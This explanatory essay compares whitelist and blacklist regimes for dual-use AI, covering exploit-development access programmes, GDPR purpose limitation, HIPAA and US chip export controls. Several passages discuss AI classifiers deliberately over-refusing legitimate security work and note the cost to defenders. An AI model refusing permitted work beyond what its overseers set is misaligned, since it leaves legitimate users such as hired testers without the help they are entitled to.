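# Permitted purposes or prohibited harms: two ways to govern dual-use AI

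## What is the difference between listing permitted purposes and banning harmful uses?

A dual-use capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is a standard example, since defenders of a computer network look for weak points to repair and attackers look for the same weak points to get in. In export control the term is narrower. *Double-edged tech*, a Centre for Future Generations policy brief on AI and computing hardware, uses the definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, which covers items with both civilian and military purposes. US rules on pathogen research use a broader definition that includes work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. AI companies also use the term broadly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies it to security capabilities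 that can help attackers as well as defenders.

Governments and companies mostly control dual-use capabilities with two kinds of list. A permitted-purpose regime (a whitelist) allows a capability to be used only for listed purposes, while a harm-based prohibition (a blacklist) allows every use except the listed harmful ones. Researchers who express these rules in formal logic call them "only-for" and "not-for" rules.

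Suppose someone asks an AI model to write a working exploit for a known software flaw. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed, such as logging in without a password. The person could be a thief or a penetration tester, a specialist the owner has hired to break in and report the results. The wording of the request and the code the model writes can be the same in both cases.

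### When either list could replace the other

If drafters knew every way a capability would ever be used, a permitted-purpose regime and a harm-based prohibition could give exactly the same answers. The first would list the uses the drafters want to allow, and the second would list all the others. If there were a hundred possible uses and the drafters approved three, the first list would have three entries and the second ninety-seven, but both would allow the same three uses.

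The two regimes stop matching as soon as somebody invents a use that was not in U when the drafters wrote. The new use appears on neither list, so the permitted-purpose regime forbids it and the prohibition allows it. A regime's default rule is how it treats a use that no list mentions.

Trade negotiators have used both kinds of list for decades. In an agreement on services, a government promises to open its market to foreign suppliers. With a positive list, used in the World Trade Organization's services agreement, the government names the sectors it promises to open and may restrict the rest. With a negative list, used in the North American Free Trade Agreement, every sector is open except those the government names. According to the European Commission's *Positive and negative listing*, either list can achieve the same degree of opening, and the EU has used negative lists with Canada and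 Japan and positive lists with Korea, Singapore and Vietnam. Adlung and Mamdouh (2013), in *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services*, found that the choice had little or no effect on how far governments opened their markets, and that political will decided the matter. Both men worked for the WTO and were defending its agreement against critics who blamed the positive list for slow progress. Still, Zhang and Sasanabanchakul (2022), in *Means of liberalization and beyond*, a survey of 187 agreements, also hold that in theory either list can produce a high level of opening, though the two lead to different negotiations and different consultations inside governments.

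Even in trade agreements, the default for unlisted cases has some effect. A negative list binds a government's future measures as well as its present ones, unless the government has reserved the right to act. Negotiators therefore often add a second annex naming sectors where the government may later introduce new restrictions. The list of service sectors is also fairly stable, so trade is close to the imaginary case where drafters know everything in advance. The uses of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to list beforehand, so the default decides more cases.

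### The default rule in computer security

Computer security has favored denying access by default for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of these, fail-safe defaults, was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credited to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this approach, now usually called "default deny", nobody has access unless they meet conditions the designer has specified.

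Their reasoning, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university security course, has two parts. First, the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, and it is safer to refuse access to those objects. Second, a mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and people soon discover it, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let somebody in, and nobody may notice in normal use.

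This argument assumes that refusal is safe, which is reasonable for a confidential file on a shared computer but less reasonable for the hired tester, because a test that never happens can leave a hole open for the thief. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, makes the related point that refusing legitimate security work can weaken defence. The guide also describes options between allowing and refusing a request outright. A provider can allow a request and monitor it, allow it once the user has passed some form of verification, or refuse it and keep watching the user. Any of these responses can be the default, and the harm from choosing the wrong one depends heavily on the field.

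### Who must prove what

Even a complete list would not show whether a request comes from an authorised tester or a thief. Drafters foresaw both uses, and either kind of list can deal with them. But there is no evidence of which one is asking, so somebody has to bear the burden of proof.

Criminal law puts that burden on the state. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025 edition) obliges member states to criminalise making, selling or obtaining a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. The article excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The thief can therefore commit a crime by producing the exploit, before accessing anyone's computer. The tester commits no crime and needs only the consent of the system's owner, not a licence.

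The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* records that the drafters debated at length whether to cover only tools made exclusively for crime. They rejected that version as too narrow, since prosecutors might find it impossible to prove. They also rejected a version that covered all devices, including lawful ones, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. They compromised on tools made "primarily" for crime, and expected this wording to keep most dual-use devices out of the offence.

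This compromise works badly for exploits. An exploit is made for breaking in, whoever commissioned it, so a court can learn little about the crime from the code's design and must still rely on intent. The treaty also lets states opt out of most of Article 6, as long as they still criminalise trade in stolen passwords and access codes.

Anthropic puts the burden of proof on the applicant in a trusted access programme, a scheme in which an AI company relaxes safeguards for vetted users doing approved kinds of work. The *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, allows exploit development only in the upper two of its three tiers. Only organisations can apply for the lower of these two, Red Team Access. A testing firm must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A company's in-house team must confirm, among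 other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

By default, approval covers work on the firm's own systems, so the hired tester needs a separate application to work for a client. A tester who works alone can apply only for the lowest tier, which does not cover exploit development. The thief is refused without anyone having to prove anything about theft.

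In principle, either kind of list could put the burden of proof on either side. A company could run a permission list and take every applicant's word, and a legislature could ban a tool and make the accused prove a lawful purpose. In practice, whoever wants to depart from the default usually has to provide the evidence, so choosing the default mostly determines who must prove what.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

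Under any policy, a model will sometimes misjudge requests because legitimate and harmful ones can look alike. A list of permitted purposes leads it to refuse more legitimate requests, while a ban on harmful uses leads it to help with more harmful ones. A security tester who is wrongly refused loses time, and the client may lose a useful test. If the model helps a thief, the person harmed is a victim who had no say in the exchange.

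Anthropic classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use" for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. It aimed to block such work for everyone until it had better means of restricting access to people it could trust, while acknowledging that the work is a routine part of a security professional's job. Its classifiers, the separate AI systems that screen requests, also had a "safety margin", meaning they blocked some requests that the company would have preferred to allow so that fewer dangerous ones slipped through. Anthropic set this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which meant blocking more requests from honest users.

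Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders have had this experience with models from several companies. OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a two-tier programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* assigns defensive work such as code review and malware analysis to Daybreak Blue, and authorised vulnerability research and exploit validation to Daybreak Red. SiliconANGLE reported that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, 95%. Some of that gap may exist because OpenAI also trained the Cyber model to be better at security work. Even so, an approved user and an unapproved one could send the same request and get very different results.

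Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to add up the two kinds of mistake. They call the balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

- **Value ratio:** (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio:** (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

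Suppose there is one thief for every hundred testers, and a theft does fifty times as much harm as a test does good. The value ratio is 0.5. A filter that completely stops 90% of thieves and 30% of testers has a targetedness ratio of 3. The product is 1.5, so the filter prevents more harm than the value it destroys. If it stopped 90% of testers too, the product would fall to 0.5 and the filter would do more harm than good. The result depends on rough estimates, especially of the number of thieves. It is also a total across different people, since the thirty testers who lose their work in the first case are not the people the filter saves from theft.

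### Rules about purposes, capabilities, users and outcomes

Purpose is only one of the things a rule can control. Anderljung and Hazell also discuss limits on what a model can do and who may have it, as well as responses after somebody has caused harm. These are easy to confuse with purpose rules because they often appear in the same policy.

A capability rule limits what the model can do for any user. If a developer trains a model to be bad at writing exploits, a security tester and a thief get the same useless answer, and nobody needs to know why they asked. OpenAI did something similar with its image generator DALL-E 2 when it filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data.

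Under a user rule, access depends on who the user is, so a company might check its customers against a government list of restricted parties. The tester passes this check and would still pass after deciding to rob the client, because the check does not cover what a person does next.

An outcome rule applies once someone has caused harm or tried to. Criminal penalties for breaking into computers are one example, but an outcome rule can also shift losses to whoever is better placed to prevent them. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of US credit card law, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50 and so gives banks a reason to invest in fraud prevention. A similar rule for AI would make the developer pay for part of the damage a thief does with its system. That would give the developer a reason to check users more carefully, without legislators having to list permitted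 purposes.

Anthropic's programme combines several types of rule. It approves kinds of work, which is a purpose rule, and it restricts Red Team Access to organisations with no more than 75 approved users each, which is a user rule. It also has a harm-based ban that applies in every tier and covers uses including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. A firm approved for red-team work therefore still may not launch a denial-of-service attack. The ban on stated malicious intent catches only users who disclose that intent.

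Regimes in other fields are mixed as well, and their main lists differ as follows.

| Regime | What is listed | Default for an unlisted use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Purposes an organisation states when it collects data | Refusal, unless the new use is compatible with a stated purpose | The organisation, then a data protection authority |
| Export control | Sensitive items, plus forbidden end uses and end users | Free export of unlisted items, unless the end use or end user triggers a control | The exporter and a government licensing office |
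| Medicine | Indications, meaning the medical uses a regulator has approved | No marketing by the company, but doctors may prescribe | The regulator before sale, the doctor for each patient |
| AI laws | Prohibited practices | Permission, sometimes with other duties attached | Public authorities, mostly afterwards |
| AI usage policies | Prohibited uses | Permission | The AI company, through classifiers and staff |
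| Trusted access programmes | Approved kinds of work for vetted users | The model's ordinary safeguards, which may block the request | The AI company, before and during access |

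## How does data protection law tie data to stated purposes?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a permitted-purpose regime in which the organisation that collects personal data, called the controller, sets the permitted purposes. A controller such as a hospital or an AI company must state why it wants the data and then keep to that purpose. The GDPR calls this principle purpose limitation. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find an early version in the US Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, under which people had to have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

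### Stating the purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR first requires that the purpose of collecting personal data be specified, explicit and legitimate. A purpose is specified if the controller has settled it by the time of collection, in enough detail to show which uses fall within it. It is explicit if it is clear enough for the people concerned and the regulator to understand. A landlord who collects tenants' ethnic origin in order to turn some of them away fails the legitimacy condition, even if he states that purpose openly.

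A controller that writes its own list of purposes has a reason to keep it vague. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, warned that phrases like "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. In 2019 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €50 million, partly because Google described its purposes too generally for users to tell what it did with their data.

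However, CNIL based that fine on the GDPR's transparency and consent rules, not on Article 5(1)(b). This fits Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's complaint that purpose limitation is "rather toothless" and often has little independent effect alongside the GDPR's other requirements. They also argue that the principle becomes unenforceable, or at least impossible to trace, once large amounts of data have passed between many parties.

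The second half of Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR bans further processing that is incompatible with the stated purpose. An unlisted use is therefore allowed if it is compatible with that purpose. This makes the GDPR less restrictive than a strict whitelist, which would ban every unlisted use.

### The compatibility test

Suppose a hospital wants to use its past treatment records to train a triage model, which would rank new emergency patients by urgency. It collected those records to treat the people in them, so training is a new purpose. If those people consent to it, or a suitable EU or national law allows it, the hospital needs no compatibility test. Otherwise it must weigh the five factors in Article 6(4). The result depends on what the hospital plans to do with the model.

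| Factor | Model for the hospital's own emergency department | Model for sale to a health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both concern emergency care at the same hospital | Weak, since pricing insurance is no part of treatment |
| Context in which the hospital collected the data | Patients expect confidentiality, but many would also expect a hospital to learn from its cases | Patients in an emergency had little choice, and would not expect an insurer to benefit |
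| Nature of the data | Health data, which counts against reuse | The same |
| Possible consequences for the people in the records | Small, unless the records leak | Higher premiums, if they later apply for cover |
| Safeguards | Coded records instead of names, and training on the hospital's own servers | Difficult to maintain once the model has left the hospital |

The first plan would probably pass and the second would almost certainly fail. But Article 6(4) doesn't say how much weight each factor carries, and its list of factors is open-ended. The hospital normally does the assessment itself, though a regulator can disagree later. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object to this self-assessment and call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary".

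Even if the new purpose passes the test, the hospital must also tell patients about it before starting and have a separate justification under Article 9, which restricts the use of health data.

The EU Court of Justice applied the compatibility test in *Digi* (C-77/21) in October 2022. After a server failure in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It did not delete the copy after the tests. In 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database and told Digi. The company reported the breach, and the Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints.

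The Court held that a company may copy customer data to test its systems and correct errors if this is compatible with the reason it first collected the data. The two purposes must have a concrete and sufficiently close link. The Court saw such a link between fixing errors and performing the customers' contracts, because errors can disrupt the service they pay for, though it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Keeping the copy longer than the tests required broke the GDPR's separate limit on storage.

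*Digi* would help a hospital that wanted to repair its existing triage software. Training a new model is further from the original purpose, and medical records are more sensitive than a subscriber's contact details.

### The exception for research and statistics

The hospital could avoid the test if its project counted as research. Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific or historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the purpose the controller first stated, if the controller adopts suitable safeguards.

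Developing a triage model would not count as a statistical purpose, because the model is meant to support decisions about particular people. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, say that statistical results must be aggregate data that nobody uses to support such decisions.

Research is more promising. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a draft for consultation in April 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) confirm that a controller reusing data for research can skip the compatibility test, though it still needs a legal basis such as consent or legitimate interest. The research must be genuine, and the draft lists six factors that point to this:

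- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- verifiable results that the researchers share
- autonomy and independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. If it misses some, the controller has to justify calling it research. Research can be for profit. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up studies bias in generative models with a university, under ethical review, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even if the start-up later uses the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not.

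The hospital could design its project like the start-up's. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the guidelines, also describes university hospitals that build a shared database from treatment records before they know which studies will use it. They ask patients for "broad consent" to research in certain medical fields. To make up for the vagueness of this consent, an independent ethics committee reviews every project and the consent expires after five years.

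The exception covers the research but not every later use of the data. According to *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a project that shifts towards commercial use needs a compatibility assessment. A hospital that published its triage study and then used the same records to build a product for sale would have to apply the five factors.

The research label is valuable, so people disagree about who deserves it. Meta told the EDPB that the six factors add requirements that appear nowhere in the GDPR, and that a recital calls for reading "research" broadly enough to include privately funded work. Meta would benefit from that reading, but it is right about the recital. But the data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from a quiz app presented as academic research, so a regulator has reason to check whether a project described as research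 really is.

### A list written by the law

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) also permits only listed uses, but regulators wrote the list. Health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them may use or disclose identifiable health information only if the rule permits or requires it. The main permitted purposes are treatment, payment and "health care operations". Others serve public interests, such as disease reporting and court proceedings. For nearly anything else, the patient must give written authorisation.

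Under HIPAA, the hospital would check whether training a triage model falls under a listed purpose, not whether it is compatible with treatment. Training a model to improve its own emergency department could count as health care operations, which include quality improvement. If the project mainly aimed to produce knowledge that applies beyond the hospital, it would be research. The hospital would then need patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or a dataset without names and other direct identifiers, covered by an agreement on its use. It would also need patients' authorisation to sell identifiable records to an insurer for pricing.

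A hospital cannot widen this list by drafting a vaguer privacy notice, but the law's own categories can be broad, and "health care operations" covers a good deal of ordinary management. Whether the list applies also depends on the type of organisation holding the data, so a fitness app that collects the same heart readings directly from its users is usually outside HIPAA. Once a hospital has removed enough identifying details, the rule no longer applies to the data.

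### Training general-purpose models

It is much harder to state a purpose for a model that can draft letters, write code and discuss symptoms. EDPB Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, dealt with part of the problem. It accepted that AI developers may be able to rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that does not require consent. The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses.

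Having a legal basis does not settle whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, and the opinion expressly left the Article 6(4) compatibility test out of its analysis. If a company collected messages to run a chat service and now wants to train a model on them, the opinion can help it argue for a legal basis but not determine whether training is compatible with running the service.

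CNIL has been more specific about the first step, stating the purpose. Under its guidance on AI development, a developer who doesn't know every future application should name the type of model and the functions it could technically perform. CNIL considers "developing a generative AI" too vague, but accepts a language model that answers questions, translates and summarises text. This is workable, but it replaces purposes with capabilities, and a doctor and a blackmailer can both use a model that summarises text.

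The EDPB's 2026 draft on research leaves the status of general-purpose training unclear. In a consultation response, Manab (2026) asked for an example that covers it. Developers usually collect pre-training data in bulk to make a model more capable, without a hypothesis to test, and the company that trains the model often goes on to sell it. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the EDPB's factors of method and independence.

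### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. As of early December 2026, it had not changed the GDPR's rules about purpose. The part on the EU's AI Act has been in force since July, but the part on data is not yet law. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the data part in the Council on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the Council.

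One proposed amendment to Article 5(1)(b) would explicitly exempt research reuse from the compatibility test. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), supported this. The amendment would change little in practice, since the EDPB already reads the law that way.

The definition of research matters more. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the Commission's definition includes technological development and allows a commercial aim. Some members of Parliament want to confirm that developing and training AI can qualify, and others want to exclude it. If Parliament and the Council agree on a broad definition that includes AI training, a developer could reuse data collected for almost any purpose without passing the Article 6(4) test. The Council's April draft was stricter and borrowed from the EDPB's six factors.

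Another proposal, now numbered Article 88bis, would confirm that developers can use legitimate interest as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. The Council had dropped the idea in its April note, arguing that regulators already accepted this legal basis and that a special article on AI would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, but the proposal was back by October. The privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the article would let large technology companies use all the data they have collected over decades with virtually no restrictions.

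That probably overstates the effect. Cornelißen notes that developers would still have to balance their interest against people's rights, and that people could still object. The article also concerns the legal basis for processing, so on an ordinary reading it leaves the ban on incompatible purposes in place. But noyb is right to worry about how the legal basis and the ban would interact. If the law declares AI training a legitimate interest, a controller will find it easier to argue that training is also a compatible purpose.

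The Council's position also has an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training material by accident. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. Our hospital could not use this exception, because it would be including the health data deliberately.

A change to the rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, could matter more to the hospital. Under the Council's text, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If the hospital gave coded records to an AI company that could not identify the patients, the company could train on them without being bound by the GDPR, including its purpose limitation rule, unless it was simply working on the hospital's behalf.

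### Attaching a purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, think the GDPR already has a gap of this kind. In their example, researchers at a university hospital train a model to predict conditions such as depression from voice recordings of psychiatric patients. The patients volunteer for clinical research, and the researchers anonymise both the recordings and the model. Since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data, the hospital can sell the model to an insurer, which can run it on people who call its hotline. The hospital can also share the anonymised recordings so that the insurer can train its own model.

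The GDPR applies again once the insurer assesses a particular caller, but the caller may have to consent to get insurance at all. Most callers never gave the hospital any data, so the purpose it stated to its volunteers does not protect these callers. Opinion 28/2024 does not close this gap. It says the GDPR does not apply to running a model that the developer has properly anonymised, and that even unlawful training should not then affect the model's later operation. The GDPR still protects any new personal data that users feed into the model.

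Under the proposed remedy, a developer could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and stay within them, even if the data was now anonymous. The hospital could not sell the voice model for insurance pricing, and an insurer that obtained the recordings could not use them to train its own pricing model.

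Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want both a model's developer and anyone who reuses it to be accountable for abusive reuse. They also want public supervision, with developers required to register models that others could turn to high-risk uses, whatever the original purpose. Their third objective is to limit harm to individuals and society, including discrimination. They argue that merely possessing a model that can infer illness from anyone's voice gives a company power over people, and that the law should control this power before the company uses it. They think the AI Act, which is based on a system's intended purpose, concentrates too much on particular deployments and too little on how models circulate.

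The proposal suits the voice model well because the purpose is narrow, the data is sensitive and the insurer's plan is clearly outside what the volunteers agreed to. Even here, it might also shut out a suicide-prevention hotline if the patients had agreed only to clinical research.

General-purpose models are a much harder case because they have no single purpose. Their training data can include news reports, recipes and forum arguments, which people wrote for many different reasons. If a model may serve only the purposes behind its data, a strict regulator would have to forbid nearly every use. But if the developer may declare a purpose such as "general assistance", the insurer can say that pricing policies is a form of assistance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier at one point require only that training on reused data be compatible with its original purpose. This requirement is more realistic, but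 it brings back the kind of test they criticise in the GDPR.

A narrower version could attach the purpose at a later stage. If a hospital further trained a general-purpose model on patient records, the resulting model could be limited to medical care while the original stayed unrestricted. This would stop an insurer from buying what the hospital's model had learned from patients, but the insurer could still give the original model a transcript of a call and ask whether the caller sounded depressed.

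## How do export controls and weapons treaties depend on the end use?

A company that wants to export advanced AI chips to China must first apply for permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The bureau asks what the item will finally be used for (the end use) and who will use it (the end user). Under the GDPR, by contrast, a hospital that wants to reuse patient records usually judges for itself whether the new purpose is acceptable.

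### Two layers of control

The first layer is the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items by their technical specifications. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends mainly on the destination country. If a licence is needed, the exporter must name the buyer, the end user and the end use, and the licence covers only the transaction in the application. The bureau can attach conditions, such as barring the buyer from reselling the item. In a case that Torres Trade Law describes, a licence required the technology company Teledyne to keep records of its product demonstrations in China, including the date, the customer and the model or serial number. The bureau later alleged that those records were missing.

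For items that need a licence, this layer is a permitted-purpose regime. The buyer may use the item only as the bureau approved and needs new permission for any other use.

The second layer, in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, also covers unlisted items. An exporter can normally ship an ordinary industrial pump to most countries without a licence. An exporter that knows the pump is going to a nuclear weapons programme needs a licence, which the bureau will almost certainly refuse. These rules, known as catch-all controls, apply to harmful end uses, chiefly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain military and military-intelligence uses. They do not restrict other uses of unlisted items, so in effect they are a harm-based prohibition, although formally they only require a licence. Part 744 also contains the Entity List of organisations that exporters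 may not supply without permission.

The layers differ in what the government has to prove. Shipping a listed chip to China without a licence breaks the rules even if the buyer uses it to detect tumours, but shipping a pump to a weapons laboratory breaks the end-use rule only if the exporter knew where it was going. That could reward exporters who never ask, so the regulations also count it as knowledge if the exporter was aware of a high probability that the pump was going there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025) adds that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence.

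### One shipment of AI chips

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which developers use to train AI models. Before January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would have presumed that it should refuse an export license. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below two performance ceilings, if they ship from the United States and the application includes the required certifications. The bureau would still presume that it should refuse a license if the same chips shipped from Singapore.

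The supplier first asks the buyer for an end-user statement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the buyer should give its line of business, its parent company's headquarters and the address where it will install the chips. It should also state whether it will use the chips itself, stock them, resell them or rent out computing power, and certify that it will not divert them to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

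Because the supplier so far has only the buyer's word, it then looks for red flags. The same guidance lists eleven for AI chips. A buyer might have almost no presence online, share an address with a company on the Entity List, or give a virtual office as the place of use. The data centre might also be unable to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. This is one of the better tests, because 2,000 H200 chips draw about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, and a front company set up to smuggle chips is unlikely to have that much power. The guidance recommends a site visit or an independent auditor to verify the data centre's claims.

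These tests can show that the buyer is a real business with a real data centre, but they reveal little about what the chips will compute. The application deals with that through promises:

- The supplier confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that no prohibited user will get remote access to them.
- It obtains a description of how the Shanghai company screens its own customers.
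- It lists the intended remote customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- It verifies that the company will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to end users it has not disclosed, unless the bureau agrees. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The last promise resembles what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want for personal data, because the restriction stays with the trained model. But the Shanghai company accepts the restriction in exchange for something it wants, and the bureau can refuse the next shipment if the company breaks the promise.

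Other conditions are unrelated to purpose. The supplier must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. The total computing performance of the chips of this type that it has sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The rule therefore requires independent testing of capability, but the evidence of purpose is mostly statements by companies that profit from the sale. The bureau says it will routinely verify the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

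After delivery, the bureau may select the shipment for a post-shipment verification. A specialist in the United States picks it out from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports, and notifies the foreign government or the company that a visit is coming. An export control officer then goes to the site to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as intended. There are three possible ratings:

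- **Favourable:** the end user is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

An officer in Shanghai can count 2,000 chips, but will find it much harder to tell whether they were used last month to train a customer-service model or a military planning tool, since the same racks can train either.

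### How many checks the bureau makes and how many fail

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 took place before shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so very few buyers receive a visit before the goods leave.

The bureau checks the smallest share of exports in the places that worry it most. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which looked at China and Hong Kong, counted 174 post-shipment verifications in fiscal year 2024, or about one for every ten thousand of the nearly 1.79 million exports. This ratio somewhat understates the coverage of sensitive exports, because the total includes all exports. But the auditors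 also found that the bureau had failed to follow up on some of the shipments it selected. Of 642 verifications between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out, and managers learned of this backlog from the audit. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, the bureau had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's companion report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), has the best recent figures on failure. It covers checks on goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. Officers made 676 such checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). About one in five therefore failed to confirm the stated end use, mostly because the officer could not complete the check.

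The true rate of diversion could be well above or below the one-fifth that the checks suggest. Specialists are supposed to choose risky shipments, which should make the failure rate higher than average, but the auditors found that they chose inconsistently. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, another went back five years, and most did not know about or use the official targeting guidelines.

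The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence exports. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the 2025 share at less than a third.

When a check on a buyer ends as unverified, the specialist is supposed to add the company to the watch list and nominate it for the public Unverified List, even though nobody has shown that it did anything wrong.

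### The rules for AI chips and model weights

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule also created controls on closed model weights, which are weights the developer has not published. These controls applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the weights had their own entry on the control list, 4E091. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes a further provision that could bring foreign-made weights under US law.

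Companies were supposed to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to tell them to keep applying for licences for certain sales. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips anywhere in the world, under a requirement that predates the Diffusion Rule.

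Meanwhile the bureau changed the rules for particular chips and countries. In 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, which had been exported to China without a licence, and in January 2026 it made exports of the more powerful H200 to China possible. A rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), effective on 10 July, let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence.

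The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinds and replaces the Diffusion Rule. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An exporter might therefore need a licence to send a chip to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur, but not to send the same chip to an American company there or an approved company in Abu Dhabi.

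The rule also covers remote access, because a Chinese company that can rent chips in another country does not need to import them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach it.

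The requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for an innocent purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already rent to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

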